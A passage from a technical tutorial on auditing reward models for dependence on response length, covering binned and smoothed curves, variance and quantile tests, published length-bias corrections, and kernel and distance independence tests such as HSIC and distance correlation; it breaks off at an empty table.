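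If the auditor centres the rewards but not the lengths, the slope in the table above shrinks from −1 to −0.5 points per hundred words, because the lengths still vary between prompts. Centring both gives the right slope but can distort a curve. *On Binscatter* (Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues, 2019), a study of binned plots in economics, shows that a more general form of this practice, removing the linear effect of other variables before plotting what remains, fails when the relationship of interest isn't a straight line.

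Example A shows how this happens. Suppose one prompt has a short and a medium answer and another has a medium and a long one. After centring, both prompts have one answer half a step below average length and one half a step above. The longer answer wins for the first prompt and the shorter one for the second, so the averages are flat and the hump is gone. Fitting the curve and the prompt averages together avoids the problem:

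$$r_{ij}=a_i+m(L_{ij})+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the reward of response $j$ to prompt $i$, $a_i$ is a constant for the prompt and $m$ is a curve that all prompts share. In the example, this fit gives medium-length answers one point more than both short and long ones. It requires at least two responses of different lengths per prompt, and it averages over prompts whose curves differ.

### Binned means and smooth curves

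A binned plot is the easiest way to see the average score. The auditor sorts the responses by length, divides them into bins of equal size and plots the average score in each. A 95% interval for a bin with $n_b$ responses and standard deviation $s_b$ is roughly the average plus or minus $1.96\,s_b/\sqrt{n_b}$. With 200 responses in the bin and a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval is the average ±0.28 points.

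Cattaneo and colleagues criticise the habit of always using 10 or 20 bins. Wide bins can hide a bend in the curve by averaging over it, and narrow ones give noisy averages. Their method chooses the number of bins that best balances these two errors. For plain averages, this number grows with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many responses justify twice as many bins.

Separate intervals can also cause false alarms. With 20 independent bins, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true average is 64%. A 95% confidence band is wider and has a 95% chance of covering the whole curve. The software documented in *Binscatter Regressions* (2019) draws these bands, chooses the number of bins from the data, and tests whether a polynomial of a given degree fits the curve. In an audit, degree 0 tests whether the average score is flat, and degree 1 tests whether a straight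 line is adequate.

Local regression gives a smoother curve. To find its height at a length $\ell$, the auditor takes the nearest fraction $f$ of the responses, known as the bandwidth, and gives response $j$ the weight

$$w_j=\left(1-\left(\frac{|L_j-\ell|}{d}\right)^{3}\right)^{3},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the farthest response included. A weighted straight line through these points gives the height at $\ell$, and repeating this at every length traces the curve. A larger $f$ makes the curve smoother but flattens narrow peaks.

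The popular robust version, LOWESS, then reduces the weight of responses far from the curve and refits. This protects the curve from stray scores, but the curve no longer follows the average. Suppose nine in ten answers of some length score close to 0 and the tenth, a rambling failure, scores −10. The average is about −1, but LOWESS gives the failures no weight and stays near 0. An auditor who wants to test mean independence should turn off the robust steps or at least compare the curves with and without them.

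A third option is a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at chosen lengths. Fitting one is a regression on several functions of length, so the prompt constants $a_i$ are easy to include.

All these plots show only the average. Cattaneo and colleagues show this with four simulated datasets that have very different scatter but identical binned plots. In example B, short answers score ±1 and long ones ±2, so the binned plot is two points at the same height.

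### Measuring how much the curve explains

The correlation ratio summarizes the plot in one number, but it is too high if the auditor computes it from the same responses used to estimate the curve. Even if the scores are pure noise, the averages in $J$ bins explain about $(J-1)/(n-1)$ of the variance among $n$ responses, which is 9.5% for 20 bins and 200 responses.

Cross-fitting avoids this by predicting each score from a curve that has not seen it. The auditor divides the prompts into ten groups, keeping all responses to a prompt together, and fits a curve to nine groups to predict the scores in the tenth. After ten rounds every response has a prediction, and the estimate is

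$$\hat\eta^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(r_i-\hat m_{-i}(L_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(r_i-\bar r_{-i}\big)^2},$$

where $\hat m_{-i}$ and $\bar r_{-i}$ are the curve and the average score from the nine groups that exclude response $i$. In the pure-noise case with 20 bins and 200 responses, the estimate averages about −0.1. A negative value means that the curve predicts worse than a constant, so the audit has found no sign that the average varies with length. The estimate errs on the low side, because a curve fitted to limited data predicts less well than the best possible curve.

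To measure how much of the dependence is nonlinear, the auditor repeats the procedure with a straight line in place of the curve. If the line explains 2% of the variance in held-out scores and the curve explains 9%, nonlinearity accounts for the other 7 percentage points. To make the comparison within prompts, the auditor first subtracts each prompt's respective averages from the rewards and the curve's predictions.

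### Looking at the spread

The simplest check on the spread is to plot the standard deviation in each bin. The auditor should first subtract the smooth curve from the scores, since a steep change in the average within a bin can inflate its standard deviation. If reward rises by 1 point per 100 tokens and the last bin spans 600 tokens, the scores in that bin have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points even if length determines them exactly. Long responses are rare, so when each bin holds the same number of responses, the last bin is usually the widest, and this error makes the spread appear to grow with length.

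Two classic tests look for a change in variance using a second, or auxiliary, regression. Both begin by fitting a straight line to the scores and squaring the residuals $e_i$. The test that Trevor Breusch and Adrian Pagan published in 1979 regresses the squares on length, and the one that Halbert White published in 1980 adds the square of length:

$$\text{Breusch-Pagan:}\quad e_i^2=\gamma_0+\gamma_1L_i+u_i$$

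$$\text{White:}\quad e_i^2=\gamma_0+\gamma_1L_i+\gamma_2L_i^2+u_i$$

If the variance is constant, the auxiliary regression should explain almost none of the variation in $e_i^2$. The test statistic is $nR^2$, the number of responses times the share of that variation the regression explains. For Breusch-Pagan, this is Roger Koenker's later version, which doesn't require Gaussian residuals. At the 5% level, the Breusch-Pagan test rejects constant variance when $nR^2$ is above 3.84, and the White test when it is above 5.99. These thresholds assume that rows are independent, but several responses to the same prompt generally aren't.

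The tests give different results on simple examples:

| Relationship between length and score | $R^2$, Breusch-Pagan | $R^2$, White |
|---|---|---|
| Example B: ±1 if short, ±2 if long | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite slopes: 0 at medium length, ±1 at both extremes | 0 | 1 |
| Example A: a hump with no scatter | 0 | 1 |
| Rare failures: ±1 if short, usually 0.5 but sometimes −2 if long | 0 | 0 |

With 100 responses, both tests give a statistic of 100 on example B. The Breusch-Pagan test does not detect the opposite slopes because the spread is equal at the two extremes of length, and a straight line in length cannot capture that pattern.

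White's result on example A is misleading. Length determines the score exactly, so there is no scatter around the true curve. The squared residuals vary only because a straight line was fitted to a curved relationship. The auditor can avoid this by taking residuals from the cross-fitted curve instead. White's test can also miss real changes in variance, for example when the variance rises, falls and rises again in a way that neither length nor its square captures.

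In the last row, long answers score 0.5 four times in five and −2 otherwise. Short and long answers then both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. No test of the mean or variance can distinguish them, even though the reward model scores one in five long answers, and no short ones, as serious failures.

Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, can. It fits a line to a chosen percentile of the scores instead of the average, by minimising

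$$\sum_i\rho_\tau(r_i-a-bL_i),\qquad \rho_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau u & u\ge 0\\ (\tau-1)u & u<0\end{cases}$$

For the 90th percentile, $\tau=0.9$, a score one point above the line adds 0.9 to the loss and a score one point below adds 0.1, so about 90% of the scores fall below the best-fitting line. In the example with rare failures, the 90th percentile falls from 1 for short answers to 0.5 for long ones, and the 10th falls from −1 to −2. In example B, the two lines move apart. If length shifted every score by the same amount, the lines would be parallel.

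The upper percentiles are also the most informative about selection. The highest of eight scores drawn at random falls, on average, at about the 89th percentile, so the slope of the 90th percentile against length gives a fair idea of how length would affect best-of-8 selection, even if the average score doesn't change with length.

A straight quantile line misses a hump in the percentile it fits, just as an ordinary regression line misses a hump in the average. Adding spline terms fixes both problems. Estimating percentiles near 0 or 100 requires many responses at each length. Prompt constants are harder to handle in quantile regression because subtracting averages preserves differences between averages but not percentiles.

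### Subtracting the curve

A developer who has fitted a curve of reward against length can subtract it. Huang and colleagues proposed this as a correction that needs no retraining and no new data. They assume that the reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on the feature, here the length in characters:

$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(L).$$

Their simpler method estimates the bias at a given length by averaging the rewards of all responses of similar length. The main method uses LOWESS with three robust steps. If $\hat r(L)$ is the height of the curve, the corrected difference between two responses is

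$$\big(r_1-r_2\big)-\big(\hat r(L_1)-\hat r(L_2)\big).$$

The method rests on three assumptions:

- Two responses have the same expected true reward whatever their lengths.
- The data contain enough responses around every length.
- The bias changes slowly with length, so that nearby responses have nearly the same bias.

With hundreds of thousands of scores, the last two are easy to accept. The assumption about true reward is more doubtful, and Huang and colleagues' results contradict it on one benchmark. In RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, the shorter response is better in 60% of pairs. The correction worked best there when they multiplied the curve by 1.4 before subtracting it, which makes the corrected reward favour shorter responses. For other prompts, the error may be in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues raise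 the same doubt about their own method, because people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons and sometimes ask for them.

Across 33 reward models, the correction raised the RewardBench score by 2.93 points on average. The largest gain was 9.01 points, and five models got worse, by at most 1.03 points. Huang and colleagues' headline figure of 3.11 points comes from a variant that first subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. Bandwidth mattered little, and the average gain stayed between about 2.7 and 3.0 points for bandwidths from 0.1 to 1. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text instead of length gave a gain of 1.86 points. Correcting for both together gave 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone.

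They also used eight reward models with a strong length bias to judge chatbots. For five of the chatbots, they measured how much the win rates changed when the instructions asked for brief or detailed answers. This measure fell from 21–38% to 9–12%.

Finally, they trained policies on the corrected scores. For each prompt, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on such preference pairs. In four combinations of policy and reward model, AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, was 7 to 10 points higher than with training on the original scores. Responses were also shorter, for example 1,867 characters instead of 2,404. The fixed penalty per character achieved much of this, and the curve improved on it by 1.4 to 4.2 points.

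The average absolute Spearman correlation between length and reward on RewardBench fell from 0.293 to 0.023. This figure is weaker evidence than the others because Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to the same responses they used to compute the correlation. Subtracting a curve should still leave a flatter average than subtracting a line, and so avoid the leftover bend in example C. It doesn't change the spread, because the same amount is subtracted from every response of a given length, so example B would be unchanged.

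### The correction within prompts

The curve is fitted to all prompts together as a function of length alone, so it includes differences between prompts. Lamparth and colleagues tested how this affects best-of-N. They used a small Llama model to generate 64 responses per prompt for general instructions from AlpacaEval and school maths problems from GSM8K. Using five reward models, they fitted the correction on some prompts and tested it on 512 others from AlpacaEval and 807 others from GSM8K.

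By the pooled measure, the correction worked. The average absolute correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037, on prompts that had played no part in the fit. But the correlations within prompts were quite different:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
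| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |

On AlpacaEval, the four newer and stronger models all ended with a preference for shorter answers. Three had previously preferred longer ones, and the fourth's slight preference for shorter ones grew. On the maths problems, all five models ended with a preference for longer answers, and for the four stronger models this preference was larger than their original one, whichever direction that had been. Only the old DeBERTa model, which originally had the strongest length preference within prompts, moved closer to zero on both.

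A straight-line version of the correction explains how this can happen. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within prompts and the slope between prompt averages:

$$\beta_{\text{pooled}}=w\,\beta_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,\beta_{\text{between}},$$

where $w$ is the share of the variance in length that lies within prompts. Subtracting the pooled line leaves a slope within prompts of

$$\beta_{\text{within}}-\beta_{\text{pooled}}=(1-w)\big(\beta_{\text{within}}-\beta_{\text{between}}\big).$$

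The result is zero only if the two slopes are equal or all the variation in length lies within prompts. Suppose the responses in the earlier example keep their lengths, but both answers to the question score 1 and both essays score 3. Within each prompt, the reward then does not depend on length. But the pooled slope is 0.5 points per hundred words, and subtracting it puts the shorter response to each prompt 1 point ahead. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correction has therefore created a 73% preference for the shorter response.

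By this reasoning, AlpacaEval prompts that draw longer responses must tend to receive higher rewards than the length preference within prompts would predict. On GSM8K, the pattern must be reversed. This is plausible because a small model probably writes long, wrong solutions to the hardest maths problems, though Lamparth and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The correction had only a small effect on the selected responses. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses on AlpacaEval, the corrected choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected ones. Two of the strong models did worse and one did better. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, but no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues reported much larger gains in win rate, but for policies trained with two older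 reward models, both among the eight with a strong length bias. They also found that the correction tended to help more on RewardBench when the length bias was stronger. The correction seems to help when the bias within prompts is large, and to do little good or some harm when it is small.

The within-prompt figures are averages of Pearson correlations, so they could be zero if every prompt shared the same hump-shaped curve or if different prompts had opposite slopes. Fitting a shared curve $m$ plus a constant for each prompt would reveal the hump. Subtracting only $m$ would avoid creating new preferences from differences between prompts. Lamparth and colleagues define a straight-line version of this correction but do not include it in their re-evaluation.

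They tested a second published correction, by Fein and colleagues, which compares long and short responses to the same prompt to find a direction in the reward model's internal representation, then removes it. The correction brought the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero for all five models, and the choices made after it won more than half of the comparisons for four of them. But when Fein and colleagues measured one reward model's pooled Spearman correlation with length on RewardBench 2, it rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after the correction. The two results come from different data, so they don't directly contradict each other, but an auditor who looked only at the pooled figure would have concluded that the correction had made the length bias worse.

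## Kernel and distance tests of independence

A test of the mean, the variance or a percentile detects one kind of change, so an auditor who picks the wrong test can miss the dependence. In the earlier example with rare failures, neither the mean nor the variance of the score changed with length. Correlating length with the cube of the score would reveal the failures, but the mean and variance would give an auditor no reason to try the cube. Kernel and distance tests combine the covariances between many transformations of length and many transformations of score into one statistic. With a suitable kernel, that statistic is zero only if length and score are independent.

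### From one covariance to many

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two items are. One simple kernel for two lengths $L$ and $L'$ is

$$(1+LL')^2 = 1\cdot 1+(\sqrt2\,L)(\sqrt2\,L')+L^2\cdot L'^2 .$$

The right-hand side shows that this kernel turns each length into a list of three numbers, 1, $\sqrt2\,L$ and $L^2$, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) defines kernels in general as inner products of transformed items. The list can be infinitely long, but the auditor never has to write it out because the kernel gives the sum directly.

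The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses one kernel for length, with transformations $u_i$, and another for score, with transformations $v_j$. Albert, Laurent and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures*, write it as a sum over all pairs of transformations:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(L,r)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Cov}\big(u_i(L),\,v_j(r)\big)^2 .$$

With the kernels $LL'$ and $rr'$, the sum has one term, the squared covariance of length and score, which is zero in examples A and B. Using $(1+LL')^2$ for length adds the squared covariance of $L^2$ and the score. In example A, where medium-length answers get the reward, that covariance is $-\tfrac29$, so HSIC is $\tfrac{4}{81}$. In example B, where the spread of the scores changes with length, the quadratic kernel has to be on the score instead. If short answers have $L=0$ and long ones $L=1$, the covariance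 of $L$ and $r^2$ is $\tfrac34$ and HSIC is $\tfrac{9}{16}$.

Even with both richer kernels, HSIC is zero in the example with rare failures, because these kernels include no power above the square. The usual choice is therefore the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(r,r')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(r-r')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Its transformations include every power of the score, each multiplied by a factor that shrinks extreme values.

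*Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) notes that if both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only under independence. A kernel is characteristic if the averages of its transformations determine the whole distribution. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the kernel $rr'$ is not, because any two distributions with the same mean have the same average of $r$. Older papers often require a universal kernel, one whose transformations can be combined to approximate any continuous function. Albert and colleagues call this condition very limiting because it suits only variables with a bounded range.

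A judge's grades and the position of an option take only a few values, and a much simpler kernel is characteristic for them: 1 if two values are equal and 0 otherwise. HSIC then becomes

$$\sum_{i,j}(p_{ij}-p_i\,q_j)^2,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of responses with position $i$ and grade $j$, and $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the separate shares. Under independence every term is zero.

### Computing HSIC from a table

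An auditor needs only the similarities between pairs of responses. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, use the estimate

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHMH)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde M_{ij},$$

where $K$ holds the similarity in length of each pair of responses and $M$ holds their similarity in score. The matrix $H$ has $1-\tfrac1n$ on the diagonal and $-\tfrac1n$ elsewhere. Multiplying by it on both sides centres a matrix, which means subtracting each entry's row mean and column mean and adding back the overall mean. The tildes mark the centred matrices. HSIC is large when pairs with unusually similar lengths also tend to have unusually similar scores.

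Take one response of each length from example A and choose bandwidths that give a similarity of ½ to lengths 200 words apart and to scores one point apart. Lengths 400 words apart then have a similarity of 1/16. The matrices, in the order short, medium, long, are

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac1{16}\\ \tfrac12&1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac1{16}&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
M=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&1\\ \tfrac12&1&\tfrac12\\ 1&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

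Centring gives

$$\tilde K=\frac1{144}\begin{pmatrix}76&-17&-59\\-17&34&-17\\-59&-17&76\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\tilde M=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&1\\-2&4&-2\\1&-2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The products of matching entries add up to 0.236, and dividing by $n^2=9$ gives an HSIC of 0.026.

How much evidence an HSIC of 0.026 provides depends on the number of responses. With only three, it is no evidence of dependence, because giving the high score to the short or the long response instead would raise HSIC to 0.059. A table with 100 responses of each length has the same HSIC, but there it is overwhelming evidence, because the average HSIC for 300 responses with unrelated lengths and scores would be about 0.0003, by a formula from Gretton and colleagues.

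### The permutation test

To decide whether HSIC is too large to be chance, the auditor needs its distribution under independence. In large samples this is a weighted sum of squared Gaussian variables, with weights that depend on the unknown distributions of length and score. A permutation test avoids having to work them out:

1. Compute the statistic $T$ from the real table.
2. Shuffle the scores among the responses, leaving the lengths in place, and compute the statistic again.
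3. Repeat the shuffle $B$ times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as $T$, add 1, and divide by $B+1$. The result is the p-value.

If 12 of 999 shuffled values reach $T$, the p-value is $13/1000=0.013$, and the auditor rejects independence at the 5% level. The auditor doesn't need to recompute the kernels, because shuffling the scores only reorders the rows and columns of $M$.

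If lengths and scores are independent, their real pairing is one more random pairing, so $T$ is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ values. Adding 1 includes the real table in the count, and Albert and colleagues show that this keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of shuffles. The smallest possible p-value still depends on the number of shuffles, and with 19 it is 0.05.

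The same procedure works for the correlation ratio, distance correlation or any other statistic. As Kim and colleagues emphasise, the guarantee holds at every sample size, while methods based on large-sample formulas lack this guarantee. The guarantee requires that shuffling leave the distribution of the table unchanged when the null hypothesis is true. This condition usually fails if the table has several responses to the same prompt and the auditor shuffles across prompts, so the auditor should then shuffle only within each prompt.

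A rejection shows that some dependence exists, but not that it is large or that it is an error.

### Distances instead of similarities

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, start from distances. Let $a_{ij}=|L_i-L_j|$ and $b_{ij}=|r_i-r_j|$, and centre both matrices as before to get $A$ and $B$. The squared distance covariance is

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(L,r)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij},$$

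and the squared distance correlation rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2(L,r)=\frac{\mathrm{dCov}^2(L,r)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}^2(L,L)\;\mathrm{dCov}^2(r,r)}} .$$

The population distance correlation between response length and reward score is zero only if the two are independent, provided both have finite means. It requires no choice of bandwidth. Measuring length in hundreds of words instead of words doesn't change it, but using the logarithm of the word count does.

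In example A, with length in steps of 200 words, the centred distances are

$$A=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}-10&2&8\\2&-4&2\\8&2&-10\end{pmatrix},\qquad
B=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}-2&4&-2\\4&-8&4\\-2&4&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their products add up to $\tfrac{72}{81}$, so the squared distance covariance is $\tfrac{8}{81}$. The same calculation for length with itself gives $\tfrac{40}{81}$, and for score with itself $\tfrac{16}{81}$. The squared distance correlation is therefore $8/\sqrt{640}=0.316$, and the distance correlation is 0.56.

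Example B has four equally likely responses: two short ones, scoring −1 and 1, and two long ones, scoring −2 and 2. The centred length distance is −½ for two responses of the same length and ½ otherwise. The centred score distances add up to −1 among the short responses, −1 among the long ones and 2 across the two groups. The products of the centred length and score distances sum to $\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1=2$, and dividing by the 16 ordered pairs gives a squared distance covariance of $\tfrac18$.

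| Relationship | dCov² | Squared distance correlation | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: medium length scores highest | 8/81 | 0.316 | 0.56 |
| B: short ±1, long ±2 | 1/8 | 0.186 | 0.43 |
| B rearranged: short −2 or −1, long 1 or 2 | 5/8 | 0.928 | 0.96 |

The last row has the same four scores as example B, and the score still determines the length exactly. The only difference is that length changes the average score instead of the spread, and the squared distance correlation is five times as large. Distance correlation is positive for both kinds of dependence, but much less sensitive to a change in spread. A low value therefore doesn't rule out a reward model whose scores vary far more for long answers than for short ones.

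Distance correlation also doesn't measure the share of variance explained, which is 1 in example A. Székely and colleagues prove that a sample distance correlation reaches 1 only when the points lie exactly on a straight line.

### Why the two methods are one

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed distance covariance and HSIC separately. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, showed that distance covariance is HSIC with a particular kernel,

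$$k(L,L')=\tfrac12\big(|L-c|+|L'-c|-|L-L'|\big),$$

where $c$ is any fixed length. Each of the first two terms depends on only one of the two responses, so centring removes them. The centred kernel matrix is then −½ times the centred distance matrix. With the same kind of kernel for the score, the two factors of −½ multiply to ¼, so HSIC is a quarter of the squared distance covariance, or $\tfrac{2}{81}$ in example A.

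The distance $|L-L'|$ can be raised to a power $q$, which gives the auditor a family of tests. Any $q$ strictly between 0 and 2 gives a measure that is zero only under independence, but at $q=2$ the kernel becomes an ordinary product and the test detects only linear dependence. The standard choice, $q=1$, gives a test between those that respond mostly to broad trends and those that respond to fine detail.

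Both methods also work when the feature is a list of numbers. One HSIC test could check the reward against all ten measures in the style audit by Fein and colleagues, and would also detect dependence on a combination of styles.

In simulations by Gretton and colleagues, HSIC detected dependence less often as the number of dimensions increased. They rotated pairs of independent variables, which made them dependent but left them uncorrelated, then added dimensions of pure noise. A test that sorts the data into bins detected the dependence far less often than HSIC, and with four dimensions it never did, even with 2,048 observations.

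### Comparing scores between two groups

For a feature with two values, such as whether an answer is hedged, an auditor can compare the two distributions of scores directly. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a kernel. Let $Z$ and $Z'$ be the scores of two randomly chosen short answers and $W$ and $W'$ those of two long ones. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(Z,Z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(W,W')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(Z,W)] .$$

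MMD is zero if the groups have the same score distribution, because scores are then as similar across groups as within them. With a characteristic kernel, MMD is zero only in that case. HSIC is the squared MMD between the actual joint distribution of length and score and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent with the same marginal distributions.

The version with distances is the energy distance,

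$$2\,\mathbb{E}|Z-W|-\mathbb{E}|Z-Z'|-\mathbb{E}|W-W'|,$$

which is twice the squared MMD with the distance kernel. In example B, a short and a long answer differ by 2 points on average, two short ones by 1 and two long ones by 2. The energy distance is $4-1-2=1$, although both groups average 0. The permutation test works as before, with the auditor shuffling the group labels. If each answer appears once with a hedge and once without, as in the audit by Fein and colleagues, the shuffles should only swap the labels within each pair.

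A different kernel can make the test more sensitive to spread. This table compares the squared MMD for example B with that for its rearranged version, where length changes the average:

| Kernel on the score | Change in spread | Change in average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, bandwidth 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 1.3 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 1 | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 2 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 7.2 |
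| Distance | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

With a narrow Gaussian kernel, the change in spread produces almost as large a value as the change in average. This is consistent with simulations by Sejdinovic and colleagues, in which the distance kernel and a Gaussian kernel performed similarly when two Gaussian distributions differed only in their means. When the distributions differed only in variance, the Gaussian kernel had what the paper calls a major advantage, though this shrank as the number of dimensions grew. An auditor who suspects a change in spread has good reason to run a Gaussian kernel test as well as distance correlation.

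### Choosing the bandwidth

The usual rule sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of responses, separately for length and score. Gretton and colleagues used this rule in their experiments, and it adapts automatically to the units. But it doesn't depend on how length and score are related, so the bandwidth it gives can be far from the best choice.

When the bandwidth is much larger than the differences between responses, the Gaussian kernel is nearly a parabola:

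$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-L')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\approx 1-\frac{L^2+L'^2-2LL'}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Centring removes the constant and the terms in $L^2$ and $L'^2$, leaving only the product $LL'/\sigma^2$. When the kernels for both length and score are wide, HSIC is approximately the squared covariance divided by a constant, so the test is hardly better than a test of the Pearson correlation. Székely and colleagues derived the same limit by shrinking the data instead of widening the kernel, and chose a measure without this weakness.

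Example A shows how quickly the signal fades. The next table gives HSIC, rescaled in the same way as squared distance correlation. The score takes only two values here, so the bandwidth of the score's kernel makes no difference.

| Bandwidth for length | Rescaled HSIC |
|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.63 |
| 200 words (median rule) | 0.26 |
| 400 words | 0.065 |
| 1,000 words | 0.010 |

The Gaussian kernel is still characteristic at a bandwidth of 1,000 words, so HSIC is positive, but most of the random variation in its estimate comes from the linear part of the kernel and hides the hump's small signal. By the large-sample approximation, a 5% test would need about 380 responses to detect this noiseless hump, compared with about 15 at a bandwidth of 200 words.

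A very narrow kernel causes the opposite problem. If all lengths are different and the bandwidth is far smaller than the gaps between them, each response resembles only itself. The matrix $K$ then has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and HSIC depends only on the diagonal of the centred score matrix. Shuffling the scores reorders that diagonal without changing its sum, so every shuffled value equals the real one and the test can never reject. (Example A avoids this only because many responses have exactly the same length.)

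Albert and colleagues make the trade-off precise. Let $\psi$ be the difference between the joint density of length and score and the density they would have under independence, and let $\psi_{\lambda,\mu}$ be a version of $\psi$ blurred by Gaussian kernels with bandwidths $\lambda$ for length and $\mu$ for score. For a test at level $\alpha$, the chance of missing the dependence is below a chosen limit if

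$$\|\psi\|^2>\|\psi-\psi_{\lambda,\mu}\|^2+\frac{C\log(1/\alpha)}{n\sqrt{\lambda\mu}} .$$

Here $\|\psi\|^2$ is the integral of $\psi^2$, and $C$ depends on that limit and on how concentrated the densities are. The first term on the right is the detail lost to blurring, which grows with the bandwidths. The second is the effect of random variation, and it doubles if the auditor halves both bandwidths. More data reduce only the second term, so the best bandwidth shrinks as the number of responses grows. For $\psi$ with about one derivative, the best bandwidth is proportional to $n^{-1/3}$, so it halves when the auditor collects eight times as many responses. The median distance stays about the same as the number of responses grows.

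Sejdinovic and colleagues simulated a case in which the median rule fails. Each variable was uniform over an interval, but their joint density varied in a fine checkerboard pattern. The median distance reflected the width of the interval rather than the scale of the pattern, and the Gaussian kernel did worse than distance covariance. Distance covariance did better still when the distances were raised to a power below 1. On rotated data like those of Gretton and colleagues, the Gaussian kernel with the median rule did better than ordinary distance covariance, so neither is the better default for every audit.

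For reward models, the test can miss a feature that is narrow relative to the range of response lengths. If responses typically differ by 500 tokens, the median rule blurs together all lengths between 50 and 200 tokens. A debiased reward model with a small remaining hump at 100 tokens, near the bend that Zhao and colleagues found, could easily pass the test. Measuring length in log tokens helps by stretching out the short end of the scale.

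### Testing several bandwidths together

Trying several bandwidths and reporting the smallest p-value produces too many false positives. The aggregated test by Albert and colleagues uses all the bandwidths but corrects for their number. Each bandwidth pair gets a positive weight $w$, with the weights summing to at most 1, and its own HSIC test at level $uw$. A second set of shuffles determines $u$, the largest value that keeps the chance of at least one false positive within $\alpha$. The aggregated test rejects independence if any of the individual tests does.

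$u$ is always at least $\alpha$, and it is often higher because tests with similar bandwidths tend to make the same mistakes. The aggregated test is therefore no more likely to miss a dependence than the best single test in the collection run at level $\alpha w$. With five equally weighted bandwidths and $\alpha=5\%$, the aggregated test is at least as powerful as the best of the five run at 1%, and the auditor doesn't need to know which one that is.

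Albert and colleagues also consider a collection in which each bandwidth is half the one before, with less weight on the narrower ones. A test using this collection can detect almost as weak a dependence as a test with the ideal bandwidth, even when the smoothness of the dependence is unknown. The loss of sensitivity is equivalent to dividing the sample size by $\log\log n$, apart from constants, and $\log\log n$ is only 2.6 for a million responses. They prove these results for a test that uses the exact null distribution, and rely on simulations to show that the version with shuffles performs similarly. Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same $\log\log n$ factor for permutation tests.

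These guarantees apply only to densities with some smoothness, and a pattern much finer than the narrowest bandwidth can still go undetected. The earlier example, in which even lengths always came with even scores, is such a pattern, though few developers would mind missing it. The density theory does not apply to grades with only a few values, but the kernel that checks whether two grades are equal has no bandwidth to choose.

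### Chatterjee's rank coefficient

Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, proposed a measure that needs neither a kernel nor a bandwidth. The auditor sorts the responses by length, replaces each score with its rank, and finds the average gap $d$ between the ranks of neighbouring responses. If no lengths or scores are tied, the coefficient is

$$\xi_n=1-\frac{3d}{n+1}.$$

If the score follows a smooth curve in length, neighbouring responses have similar ranks and $d$ is small. For 1,000 responses whose scores follow a symmetric hump exactly, $d$ is about 2 and $\xi_n$ is 0.994. If length and score are unrelated, $d$ is $(n+1)/3$ on average, so $\xi_n$ averages zero.

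As the sample grows, $\xi_n$ approaches a value that is 0 only under independence and 1 only if length determines the score. It measures how well length predicts the score, so swapping the two variables can change the answer, which is what Chatterjee intended. A second formula handles ties, and the limiting values for the two examples are:

| Example | Predicting score from length | Predicting length from score |
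|---|---|---|
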